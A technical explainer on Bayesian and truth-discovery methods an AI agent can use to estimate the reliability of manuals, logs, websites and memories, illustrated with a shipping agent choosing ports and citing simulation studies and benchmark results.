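If the agent is certain that the claim is true, P is 1 and the factor in brackets is x, which has the same effect as adding a success to a Beta distribution. If P is 0.5, the factor is the same for every x, so the estimate doesn't change. In between, the report counts as part success and part failure. Suppose the source starts at Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, and makes a claim that the agent thinks is 20 per cent likely. The agent's belief in the claim rises to 0.33, and the source's mean reliability falls to 0.58.

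The model can represent a source that is systematically wrong, but an agent that never finds out whether reports were true may never recognise one. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that started with a Beta(2, 1) prior on the source's reliability and no opinion about the claim, then received ten reports on it from one source. Agents using Olsson's model or a version of Bovens and Hartmann's did not learn that a source was systematically wrong, and were about as accurate as an agent whose trust never changed. An agent that starts with some trust comes to believe the false reports, so each further report seems to confirm that the source is reliable. Agents using Olsson's model did better when they knew in advance how often such claims were true, but they still made large errors in many cases.

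Checking outcomes avoids this problem. After ten checked claims, all false, Beta(2, 1) becomes Beta(2, 11), whose mean is 0.15. A developer who can check outcomes therefore gets most of the benefit of Olsson's model from the Beta-Bernoulli model, if the software lets a source's estimated reliability fall below chance and then treats that source's reports as evidence against what they claim.

### Estimates by kind of claim

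A single estimate of the manual's reliability would hide any difference between its record on customs forms and its record on refrigerated cargo, but if the agent made a separate estimate for each kind of claim, each would rest on very few checks. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses the source's record on other kinds of claim as the prior for a new kind.

Suppose the manual was right in 90 of 100 checks on other subjects, but in only one of three on refrigerated cargo:

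| Method | Estimate for refrigerated cargo |
|---|---|
| Ignore the other subjects and start from Beta(1, 1) | 0.40 |
| Partial pooling, starting from Beta(9, 1) | 0.77 |
| Treat all 103 checks alike | 0.88 |

A Beta(9, 1) prior keeps the manual's general success rate of 0.9 but gives it the weight of only ten observations. If the manual were then right in 10 of 30 checks on refrigerated cargo, the pooled estimate would fall to 0.48. As checks accumulate, the record on that subject outweighs the general rate. The prior should be strong if the source performs about equally well on all subjects and weak if its record varies widely between them. With enough subjects, a hierarchical model can estimate this variation from the data.

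The developer also has to decide how narrowly to define each kind of claim. A strike that closes a port to refrigerated cargo could count as a closure, a strike or a refrigerated-cargo problem, and the manual may be more accurate on some of these than on others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no formula fully solves it. A sensible starting point is to separate kinds of claim only when there is a reason to expect different errors, such as different authors or revision dates.

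### Giving less weight to old evidence

In all these models, an old check counts as much as a recent one. That is a problem if the manual gets a new edition or a port changes its rules. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, add a forgetting factor, γ, to the Beta-Bernoulli model. They use it to track whether propositions are true, but it works in the same way for sources. At each step the agent multiplies both counts by γ before adding the new result, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

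new α = γ × α + y

new β = γ × β + (1 − y)

The total count therefore becomes γ times its old value plus 1, and it settles at 1/(1 − γ), where the loss equals the gain. This limit is the effective memory length. A γ of 0.95 gives a memory of 20 observations, and 0.999 gives 1,000.

A short memory lets the estimate adapt quickly but keeps it fairly uncertain. If a source is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the estimate settles at about 0.09 when γ is 0.95 and 0.01 when γ is 0.999. If the source's reliability then drops to 20 per cent, the average estimate falls below 50 per cent after about 14 checks when γ is 0.95 and about 690 when γ is 0.999.

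Chong and colleagues simulated such a drop after 500 steps. The agent with a γ of 0.95 had noisier estimates but recovered fastest, as expected. Surprisingly, the agent with a γ of 0.999 recovered more slowly than one that forgot nothing. They attribute the slower recovery to its memory of 1,000 observations. But with one observation per step, the agent would hold only about 394 observations' worth of evidence after 500 steps, compared with 500 for the agent that forgot nothing, so something else in the simulation must have caused the delay.

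The shipping agent should reduce the counts as time passes, because a manual can go out of date even if nobody checks it. This makes the effective memory shorter than the formula suggests. With a γ of 0.95 per month and two checks a year, the counts settle at an average of about three checks' worth of evidence.

Multiplying both counts by γ also leaves the mean unchanged. If nobody has checked a manual for years, its Beta(8, 2) estimate would become less certain but keep its mean of 0.8. To move an untested source back towards its starting estimate, the agent should reduce only the evidence added since the start. If the manual started at Beta(1, 1), that evidence is seven successes and one failure. Halving these counts to 3.5 and 0.5 gives a mean of 0.75, and cutting them to a tenth, 0.7 and 0.1, gives 0.61.

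Chong and colleagues suggest handling sudden changes by resetting the effective sample size when a result is very surprising. A developer can also reset the manual's record when a new edition arrives, without waiting for errors to reveal the change.

### What each model cannot represent

| Model | What it cannot represent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-Bernoulli | A pattern in the errors | A manual that is wrong only during strikes can have the same counts as one that is wrong at random |
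| Separate rates | The size of an error | A predicted delay that is wrong by an hour counts the same as one that is wrong by a week |
| Bovens and Hartmann | A steady error rate between perfect and random | A good manual with a few misprints |
| Olsson | Different rates for false claims and omissions | A list that is incomplete but otherwise accurate |
| Estimates by kind of claim | A cause of error that the chosen kinds don't capture | One careless author who wrote pages on several subjects |
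| Forgetting factor | Conditions that return | A port that closes every winter, when the agent has forgotten most of last winter's evidence |

A developer can combine some of these models, for example by giving each kind of claim its own false-claim and omission rates and applying a forgetting factor to them. Each addition leaves fewer checks per estimate, and the shipping agent sees only one or two closures a year, so it should probably start with two counts per source for each broad kind of claim.

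None of these models, in the forms given here, represents a source that chooses when to be wrong. A source could tell the truth about 50 minor claims, bringing the agent's estimate of its reliability to Beta(51, 1), and then lie about an important one. The agent would give that lie a 98 per cent probability of being true.

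## Updating reliability from verified outcomes

All of these models start from claims that someone has already marked true or false. In practice, the agent has to judge which claims are true from its results, and a result may test only one of two conflicting claims, or neither. If the agent credits a source for a claim that the result didn't test, its estimate of that source's reliability will become more certain but no more accurate.

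### One pass through the loop

Suppose the usual port has closed and there are four alternatives, A to D. The replacement is listed as port A in the manual and port B in the log. The agent records both claims before acting because it may rewrite its log after seeing the result. Without that record, it would score the rewritten claim instead of the original.

The agent next sends a booking request to port A and compares the reply with each claim separately:

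| Reply from port A | Manual ("A will accept") | Log ("B will accept") |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because the terminal is closed | Add a failure | No change |
| Accepted, and only one port can accept | Add a success | Add a failure |
| Accepted, but other ports might accept too | Add a success | No change |
| Refused because the customs form was invalid | No change | No change |
| Timed out | No change | No change |

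The agent should raise its estimate of a source's reliability only if the result shows that the source's claim was true, and lower it only if the result shows the claim was false.

### Partial feedback

With four ports, a refusal at port A shows that the manual was wrong but not which port is right. Researchers call this bandit feedback. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of a program that labels an image and asks a person whether the label is correct. If the answer is no, the program still doesn't know the correct label.

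If an agent credits the log every time the manual fails, a log that is no better than chance can look reliable. Suppose that exactly one of the four ports will accept the cargo and that the log's port is chosen at random. When the manual's port has failed and the log lists a different one, the log is right a third of the time. After 12 such failures, an agent that started the log at Beta(1,1) and credited it every time would hold Beta(13,1), with a mean of 0.93. If the agent instead tried the log's port each time and updated on the result, it would record about four successes and eight failures, which gives Beta(5,9) and a mean of 0.36.

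A refusal at port A is slight evidence that the log is reliable, since the log named a different port. If the log starts at Beta(3,1), the four ports are equally likely to be correct, and the log's errors are spread evenly across the wrong ports, Bayes' rule raises the log's mean reliability from 0.75 to 0.764. Counting the refusal as a full success would raise it to 0.80. It is simpler to leave the log's counts unchanged until port B replies, since the agent will probably try that port next.

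This mistake can also occur in formal theories. *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (Hunter, 2024) describes an agent that receives reports, makes an observation, and raises its trust in every source whose report is consistent with the observation. The log's claim about port B is consistent with port A being closed, so this rule would raise trust in the log. In Hunter's example, a witness reports a forced door and a crowbar, and an investigator then finds a crowbar. Some added trust is reasonable there because the investigator has confirmed part of the report, but a refusal at port A confirms nothing the log stated.

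### Failures with several possible causes

A failed task doesn't always mean that a source was wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that an agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, with the error introduced in only one. Language models are poor at finding that step. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a model that judged the whole run at once identified the right step in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, and a method that divided the analysis into parts did so in 28 to 31 per cent. Deciding which of two sources was wrong is easier than finding one bad step among hundreds, but an agent still shouldn't treat a model's diagnosis as a verified outcome.

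It is better to change the suspected cause and try again. DoVer, a debugging method described in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), does this by editing an intermediate state of a failed run and checking whether the failure disappears. The shipping agent could correct its customs form and resend the same request to port A. If the port then accepts it, the manual was right.

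When the agent can't repeat a failed attempt, it can weight the update by the probability that the manual was wrong. Suppose the manual's estimated reliability is 0.8 and the agent's paperwork spoils one in ten requests that would otherwise succeed. The probability of a failure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the probability that the manual was wrong given a failure is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. The agent adds 0.71 to the manual's failures and 0.29 to its successes. Starting from Beta(8,2), the manual's mean falls to 0.75, compared with 0.73 if the agent counted the whole failure against the manual.

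Assigning credit is also difficult when the agent uses several memories at once. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) presents BEAM, a system that keeps a Beta distribution for the probability that a memory will help with the current task. After each task, BEAM repeats it, leaving out one retrieved memory at a time. If the agent succeeds with a memory and fails without it, the memory gets credit. On three benchmarks, this worked better than testing each memory alone against no memory.

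The shipping agent can't repeat the same voyage, so it could use this method only in simulation. The method also undervalues sources that agree. If the manual and the log both name the right port, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to have helped. BEAM partly corrects for this by also crediting a memory for successful runs that included it. Even with this correction, BEAM measures usefulness rather than truth, since a correct statement about customs forms may make no difference to a particular booking.

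### Late results

Some results arrive days after the decision, so the agent should give each claim an identifier and keep it open until the matching result arrives. If nothing arrives by a set deadline, the agent should close the claim as unobserved and leave the counts unchanged.

Delays can also bias the estimate when failures are reported sooner than successes. Suppose the agent makes ten bookings from the manual, eight of which will succeed, and that ports refuse within an hour but take two weeks to confirm. On the first evening the agent has two failures and no successes, so an estimate that started at Beta(1,1) would fall to 0.25. Two weeks later it would be 0.75. To avoid this, the agent can wait until all ten bookings have had time to produce a result, then update on them together.

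A result may also reflect something the agent stored many tasks earlier. *MemQ* (2026) passes credit back along provenance paths, from a memory to the earlier memories the agent built it from. This improved performance on eight benchmarks, but credit for usefulness and credit for truth can differ here too. For example, if a rule inferred from accurate records fails, the agent should lower its reliability estimate for the rule but not for the records.

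### Noisy results

Some systems use a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. Singh cites an audit by Penfield Labs of a model used to judge answers on the LoCoMo benchmark. The model accepted up to 63 per cent of intentionally wrong answers, and about 6.4 per cent of the benchmark's reference answers contained errors.

If a judge accepts every true claim and 63 per cent of false ones, a source that is right half the time will pass 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63, or 81.5 per cent, of its checks. More checks will only make the agent more certain of the wrong figure. A developer can correct it by measuring how often the judge accepts claims already known to be true or false:

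reliability = (pass rate − rate of accepting false claims) / (rate of accepting true claims − rate of accepting false claims)

Here this gives (0.815 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.5.

The correction fails if the judge makes different errors with different sources, for example by accepting more false claims written in the formal style of a manual. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) distinguishes feedback that is noisy but unbiased from feedback that is systematically misleading. It argues that a learner relying only on immediate signals such as rewards may be unable to tell which it is receiving, and can become confident in a false belief. A developer should therefore check some of the judge's decisions on each source against replies from the ports.

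### The self-confirming update

A more serious error is to update the counts when the agent chooses a source, before it sees a result. Suppose the manual starts at Beta(5,5) and the log at Beta(5,3), as in Shahmansoori's framework. At each conflict, the agent follows the source with the higher mean, then adds a success to that source and a failure to the other.

The log wins the first conflict because 0.625 is higher than 0.5. The update then raises the log's mean and lowers the manual's, so the log wins the next conflict too, and every one after that. After n conflicts:

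log's mean = (5 + n) / (8 + n)

manual's mean = 5 / (10 + n)

Neither formula depends on which port accepted the cargo. The means would be the same if the manual had been right every time:

| Conflicts | Manual, no checks | Log, no checks | Manual, with checks | Log, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
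| 20 | 5/30 = 0.17 | 25/28 = 0.89 | 25/30 = 0.83 | 5/28 = 0.18 |

The last two columns assume that the manual is always right and that only two ports are possible, so each check settles both claims. After 20 unchecked conflicts, it would take 22 checks in a row in the manual's favour to put it back ahead, compared with two at the start.

One passage in Shahmansoori's paper describes this rule. After the agent resolves a conflict, the winning source gains a success and the losing source gains a failure. That passage does not mention checking the outcome, although others link the update to correct and incorrect outcomes. Thompson sampling, which chooses between sources by a random draw from each posterior, would give the manual a 29 per cent chance of winning the first conflict, but the agent would still reward whichever source it chose.

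The loop can also pass through people. If the agent recommends port B and a planner adds that advice to the next edition of the manual, the manual will appear to confirm the log independently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models groups whose members count the same evidence more than once in this way, and proves that they can settle permanently on a false belief if they trust each other enough. In a group of 101, this can happen if the people and the AI discount each other's beliefs by less than a factor of ten.

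### Testing the source that is losing

Updating only on checks prevents the agent from inventing evidence, but the agent may still lack evidence about the source it doesn't follow. Suppose several ports may accept the cargo. The log is right 80 per cent of the time and a new edition of the manual is right 95 per cent of the time, but the agent's estimate of the manual's reliability is only 0.5. If the agent always follows the source with the higher mean estimate, it will keep using the log and never discover that the manual is better.

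Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the same problem in software that decides where to send police. Officers find crime where the software sends them, the software learns from what they find, and it sends them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. In their model, crimes reported by residents weakened this feedback loop but didn't remove it. Changing the data the software learned from removed the loop and allowed the software to learn the true rates.

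The agent should therefore sometimes test the source it would normally reject, preferably when a mistake would do little harm. With one or two closures a year, testing one conflict in ten would mean one test every five to ten years. The shipping agent should instead send both ports a booking request whenever it can cancel one for free.

The reliability estimate also depends on which claims the agent tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the same problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they chose to test, which can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Suppose the manual is right in 95 per cent of ordinary closures and 50 per cent of strikes, and strikes make up a tenth of closures. Its overall reliability is about 0.9, but an agent that checks the manual only during strikes will estimate it at 0.5. The agent can avoid this by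 choosing some checks at random or keeping a separate estimate for strikes.

### When every result is neutral

The opposite fault is an estimate that never moves. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, found this fault in their own memory system for agents in August 2026. The system keeps a Beta distribution for each source, adding a reward r between 0 and 1 to the success count and 1 − r to the failure count. It had recorded 629 observations of 37 sources, all with a reward of 0.5, the default when there was no evidence.

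A reward of 0.5 adds half a success and half a failure. The mean stays at 0.5 but the variance shrinks, so the agent becomes more certain that the source is average. If a source starts at Beta(1,1), 17 such rewards (the average number here) reduce the standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.11. Real evidence then has less effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that one success would raise the mean of a new source by 0.167, but that of a source with 200 neutral rewards by only 0.0025.

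They found the same pattern in a component that learns how to search the memory, and mismatched identifiers were one cause. Some searches were filed under placeholder names, which the software that matched searches to results was designed to ignore. Each part worked correctly on its own, but together they prevented any result from reaching the learning component. The researchers could not determine how much of the earlier record this explained.

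When the repaired system has no evidence about a search, it closes the search as unobserved and leaves its counts unchanged. In a test with 120 searches and simulated use of the results, no estimates changed with the old identifiers, while all 82 estimates in use changed with the corrected ones. None changed in a control with correct identifiers but no relevant use. On the researchers' live system, the search estimates were still 0.5 because the few results that had arrived also carried a reward of 0.5.

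### Tests that expose both faults

A developer can check for both faults if the software logs every change to the counts, along with the claim, result and reward that caused it.

| Test | Self-confirming update | Neutral rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Match each change in the counts to an outside result | Changes have no matching result | Changes have no matching result |
| List the different rewards recorded | Always 1 for the chosen source and 0 for the other | Always 0.5 |
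| Compare each source's mean with its starting value | The mean has moved, so the test misses the fault | The mean has not moved |
| Mark every tested claim as false in a copy of the results, then recalculate | The means do not change | The means do not change |

The last test is the most useful because it catches both faults even if the developer doesn't know the cause. In a working system, the mean of every tested source would fall.

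Bhardwaj and colleagues built the comparison with starting values into their software as an automatic check. The check can raise a false alarm when a source has been right exactly half the time. Its overall result can also hide a problem, because it reports movement if even one source's mean has moved. A developer should therefore read the result for each source separately, and only after that source has had enough observations for its mean to move.

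## Estimating reliability without verified outcomes

An agent often never finds out which of its sources was right. For example, if port B accepts the cargo, the agent may never learn whether port A would have taken it too. The agent can still estimate reliability by comparing its sources' claims with one another or with what it already believes, but these estimates depend on assumptions that it can't test without checking some outcomes.

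### Truth discovery

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that estimate the right answers and the reliability of the sources together. A source's estimated reliability is high if it often gives answers that the method accepts, and the method accepts answers that reliable sources support. Because each estimate depends on the other, the program starts with a guess and updates them in turn until the results stop changing.

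Suppose the manual, the log and a port authority's website all list a replacement port for each of four past closures, and nobody has checked the entries.

| Closure | Manual | Log | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B |
| 2 | C | C | D |
| 3 | A | D | D |
| 4 | A | B | C |

In the first round, every source has a weight of 1, so the method takes a majority vote. Port B wins for closure 1, port C for closure 2 and port D for closure 3, while closure 4 is a three-way tie. The method then scores each source by the share of its answers that won, counting the tie as a third of a win. The manual scores 1.33 out of 4, or 0.33. The log scores 0.83 and the website 0.58.

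In the second round, these scores become the weights. The first three answers stay the same, but port B now wins closure 4 with 0.83, against 0.58 for port C and 0.33 for port A. The new scores are 0.25 for the manual, 1.00 for the log and 0.50 for the website. A third round would change nothing, so the method stops.

Majority voting could only have broken the tie at random. With more uneven weights, truth discovery can select an answer that most sources reject. In an example from Li and colleagues, two of three sources give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, but truth discovery selects Hawaii because the third source does better on the other questions.

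However, the log's perfect score is too high. Its answer for closure 4 was accepted because the log already had the highest weight, and that acceptance then counted in the log's favor, which is a mild form of the self-confirming update. Four unchecked answers are also far too few to justify a reliability of 1.00.

### The latent truth model

*A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao et al., 2012) presents a method that judges whether a claim is true using each source's record on all the other claims, so that a source gets no credit for its own vote. The method also allows several answers to be true at once, as when a film has several actors or several ports accept refrigerated cargo.

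Their example is the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint, while Netflix lists only Radcliffe. An invented site called BadSource.com lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Grint and Depp each appear on one list out of three, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp. A single accuracy figure for each source doesn't help much either. Netflix and BadSource.com each classify two of the four actors correctly, but Netflix only omits actors, while BadSource.com omits Grint and adds Depp.

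The latent truth model therefore gives each source separate rates for listing true items (its sensitivity) and false ones (its false positive rate). These are the p and q described earlier, but here the program has to estimate them without knowing which items are true.

The program begins by marking every item true or false at random. It then goes through the items one at a time, calculates the probability that each is true from the sources' current rates on the other items, and marks it true with that probability. Changing a mark changes the sources' counts, which affect the calculation for the next item. After many passes, the program estimates the probability that an item is true as the share of later passes in which it was marked true. "Latent" refers to the truth of each item, which the program has to infer because it can't observe it.

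Zhao and colleagues tested the model on 48,153 claims about book authors from 879 online sellers and 108,873 claims about film directors from 12 sources. People checked the answers for 100 books and 100 films. A version that reuses rates learned from earlier data classified 99.5 per cent of the book authors correctly. For film directors, it accepted 91 per cent of the true claims and 15 per cent of the false ones.

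These results depend partly on the prior. The researchers started every source with a low false positive rate because otherwise "the model could flip every truth" and still fit the claims well. That solution reverses every answer and swaps the good sources with the bad ones.

### Why two sources are not enough

With two sources that only ever disagree, the claims can't show which is better. Let r₁ be the manual's reliability and r₂ the log's. Assume that each question has two equally likely answers and that the sources err independently. When they disagree, either the manual is right and the log is wrong, or the reverse. The likelihood of n disagreements is therefore:

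L(r₁, r₂) = {½ × [r₁ × (1 − r₂) + (1 − r₁) × r₂]}ⁿ

Swapping r₁ and r₂ only reorders the two terms inside the square brackets, so the likelihood stays the same. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability that the manual is the reliable source and the probability that the log is by the same number, so their ratio stays at its prior value however large n is. The same is true with four equally likely ports if each source's errors are spread evenly, although both sources may then be wrong.

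Suppose the agent knows that one source is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and assigns a probability of 0.6 that the log is the better one. After 100 unchecked disagreements, that probability is still 0.6. If the agent then checks one disagreement and finds that the manual was right, the probability that the manual is the better source rises from 0.4 to 0.96.

When an agent is unsure how reliable its sources are, unchecked disagreements can strengthen its initial guess about which source is better without showing which one was right. Suppose the manual and the log start with Shahmansoori's priors of Beta(5, 5) and Beta(5, 3), and disagree ten times about which of two ports is correct. Exact Bayesian updating lowers the manual's mean reliability from 0.50 to 0.37 and raises the log's from 0.63 to 0.70. Constant disagreement is evidence that one source is good and the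 other bad, and the priors favour the log as the good one. If the priors had been swapped, the same ten disagreements would have favoured the manual.

To learn which source is better, the agent needs a verified outcome, another source, or separate knowledge of which ports are likely to accept.

### What a third source adds

Three sources can reveal more because the agent can compare how often each pair agrees. For questions with two answers, if sources 1 and 2 err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate a₁₂ is therefore r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which can be rewritten as:

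2a₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1) × (2r₂ − 1)

Three sources give three equations of this kind with three unknown reliabilities. As long as no source is exactly at chance, the agent can solve them:

(2r₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose that over many questions the manual and the log agree 74 per cent of the time, the manual and the website 66 per cent, and the log and the website 62 per cent. For the manual, (2r₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so 2r₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The reliabilities of the manual, the log and the website are then either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or one minus each of these, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

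These two solutions fit the agreement rates equally well, so the agent must assume that most of its sources are better than chance. A weaker assumption is enough when questions have many possible answers, because independent sources that are wrong will usually give different wrong answers. A few reliable sources can then stand out by agreeing with one another.

The assumption that sources err independently is harder to drop. Suppose the website copies the manual, which is right 70 per cent of the time, while the log is right 90 per cent of the time. The manual and the website always agree, and each agrees with the log in 66 per cent of cases. The equations then give the manual and the website a reliability of 1.00 and the log 0.66. The agent would rank its best source last, and collecting more claims would make it more confident in that wrong ranking.

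### Cross-checking sources during retrieval

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park et al., 2024) applies truth discovery to a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Ordinary retrieval pools documents from every source and selects the most relevant, so an unreliable source can dominate by supplying relevant but false information. The paper's system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate.

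Before use, the model answers a set of test questions several times, each time with documents from only one source. Software groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote on each question. A source's reliability, r, is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, excluding questions for which it had no relevant documents. The software then sets each source's weight to Nr − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the process until the weights settle. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 1/9, the rate expected from guessing among nine answers, gives a weight of zero.

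The researchers built nine artificial sources, some right 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent. Each covered about 60 per cent of the questions. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the result. With a small Llama 3 model and questions that people had typed into Google, it answered these shares correctly:

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
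|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did no better than a majority vote when one source was bad, but much better when seven were. It did almost as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even when the two good sources were outnumbered.

Cross-checking worked in this test because the bad sources chose their wrong answers independently from nine options. When both had an answer, two good sources agreed about 81 per cent of the time, and two bad ones only about 10 per cent. If the bad sources had all given the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, they would have agreed 82 per cent of the time, and seven of them would have outvoted the two good ones. The test shows that cross-checking can handle a majority of unreliable sources when their errors are scattered, but it provides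 little evidence about sources that repeat one another.

A second difficulty is that the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the source's documents. In one test, when a source held only irrelevant documents, the model still gave the correct answer 26 per cent of the time, so the source would have earned credit for information it didn't contain. A filter that replaces an answer with "I don't know" when the documents don't support it cut this rate to 4 per cent. In a test with four bad sources that had few relevant documents, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 53.7 to 49.0 per cent.

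The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and one social media account by checking their claims against the top 20 results from Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 based on fact-checkers' verdicts. The searches may have returned fact-checkers' articles on the same claims, which would make this task easier than cross-checking an operations manual. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where few other sources exist, and that it would not react quickly if somebody hacked a reliable account.

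### Copied evidence

An agent's memory can create a false majority without any outside help. Suppose the agent reads a document that names port A, and the document is right 70 per cent of the time about questions with two answers. The agent stores a summary, a plan based on it, a note about the plan and two more versions. If it treats all five memories as independent evidence, the probability of port A is:

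0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986

The agent has still read only one document, so the correct probability is 0.7. Treating its memories as five independent sources can change its decision. If a separate source with a reliability of 0.9 then names port B, the probability of port A should fall to 0.21, but this error leaves it at 0.88.

Deleting near-identical text would not fix this, because the copies may be worded differently. Grouping memories by source and merging each group can lose information, because two entries from the same inspection report may contain separate observations, such as one about the berth and another about the cranes.

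*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for this problem called CAMA, designed for groups of language-model agents that share a memory. For each question, CAMA retrieves ten memories and uses a trained network to sort them into up to six latent sources, which are inferred pieces of underlying evidence. A memory can belong partly to several sources. A memory's recorded origin influences the sorting but doesn't determine it, so two memories from one document can count separately when they bear on the question in different ways.

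The presence of a latent source depends on the memory most strongly assigned to it, so more copies don't increase it. If pⱼ is the share of the total presence that belongs to source j, the effective number of independent sources is:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If four memories are copies from one source and a fifth comes from another, each source has a share of one half and N is 2. For each answer, CAMA averages the support within each latent source, then sums these averages, weighted by the sources' estimated reliability. If N is low or the answers' scores are too close, it can search again with different wording or trace a memory back to its parent, up to three times.

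To test the system, the researchers added paraphrases and summaries to three memory benchmarks so that copies of wrong evidence sometimes outnumbered the right evidence. On one of these, MemoryAgentBench, they measured how often each system recovered the right answer in such cases:

| Method | Right answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 38.7% |
| MADAM-RAG, in which several agents debate the evidence | 60.7% |
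| CAMA without sorting into latent sources | 48.2% |
| CAMA without the influence of provenance | 63.4% |
| CAMA | 71.2% |

Sorting the memories made the largest difference, and provenance added about eight percentage points. CAMA used 4.2 language model calls per question, compared with one for ordinary retrieval and 10.6 for MADAM-RAG.

CAMA still needs checked answers, because Lin and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers. They also created the copies and recorded each link. An agent whose old memories lack such records could not trace them, and its copies may be harder to recognise than deliberate paraphrases. For new memories, the shipping agent can more easily record their provenance. An inferred grouping is most useful for memories stored before the agent began doing this.

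### Trusting a source because its claims seem plausible

An agent with only one source can still judge that source by comparing its claims with the agent's own beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based updating, as opposed to outcome-based updating, which relies on checking whether claims are true. In Olsson's model, which is one version of belief-based updating, claims the agent considers likely raise the source's estimated reliability, and unlikely claims lower it.

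How well this works depends on where the agent's beliefs come from. Suppose an unfamiliar website starts at Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, and makes ten claims about ten different ports. The agent already has an opinion on each claim from other evidence. Olsson's formula for the new weights then gives these results:

| Agent's prior belief in each claim | Website's mean reliability after ten claims |
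|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0, because checks showed the claims to be false | 0.15 |

The agent learns nothing about the website if it has no opinion on the claims, but if it has firm beliefs based on good evidence, it learns nearly as much as it would from checking all ten.

The method is weaker when the agent forms its belief from the same reports it uses to judge the source. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, ran the first of the ten-report simulations described earlier. In that simulation, belief-based updating was slightly less accurate than fixed trust when the source was clearly better than chance.

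The order of the reports also affects the result. Suppose the agent's trust in the website starts at Beta(2, 1), the agent considers two ports equally likely, and the website names port A three times and then port B three times. An agent that updates its belief and its trust after each report ends with a probability of 0.56 for port A. If the port B reports come first, that probability is 0.44. An agent with fixed trust would return to 0.5 in both cases. The agent that updates its trust forms a belief from the early reports, then finds the later ones less credible because they contradict it.

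An agent can remove this effect by keeping every report and recalculating from its original priors each time. But Merdes and colleagues point out that its initial guess about the source's reliability then determines how much weight every report gets, and that more reports never correct this guess.

*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) concludes from simulations that using an agent's beliefs to update its estimate of a source's reliability can work better than keeping that estimate fixed, if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. But agents using Olsson's model did worse than agents with fixed trust when the source was very reliable and claims of the kind it reported were nearly all true or nearly all false. This happened even when the agents knew how often such claims were true, because their expectations were so strong that they almost ignored the reports.

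The risks grow when agents share their conclusions. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents, each receiving its own evidence that was right 66 per cent of the time. Agents that updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust later got closer to it. Some of the updating groups split into camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

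Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found the same kind of split in networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents. Splits became more common as the networks grew. Agents with fixed trust never split when they worked alone, but belief-based updaters sometimes did, and communication made splits more likely for both. The two strategies had similar average accuracy, so in those tests belief-based updating added division without much benefit. The simulated agents were simple Bayesian programs, and language models that share a memory may behave differently.

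Fixed trust does surprisingly well because an agent doesn't need to know a source's exact reliability. If reports are independent and the source is better than chance, an agent that assumes any fixed reliability between 0.5 and 1 will reach the right answer given enough reports. An inaccurate figure mainly affects how quickly it gets there. The figure matters more when the agent has only a few reports or when a mistake would be serious.

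The case for belief-based updating is strongest when the agent has no track record for the source and won't get one. The 2024 paper gives the example of a witness whom a court hears once, about a single event. The court may first look for indirect signs of reliability that have been tested on other people. If there are none, it can either assume that the witness is moderately reliable or judge the witness partly by how plausible the testimony is. Ignoring plausibility would mean trusting an absurd statement as much as an ordinary one.

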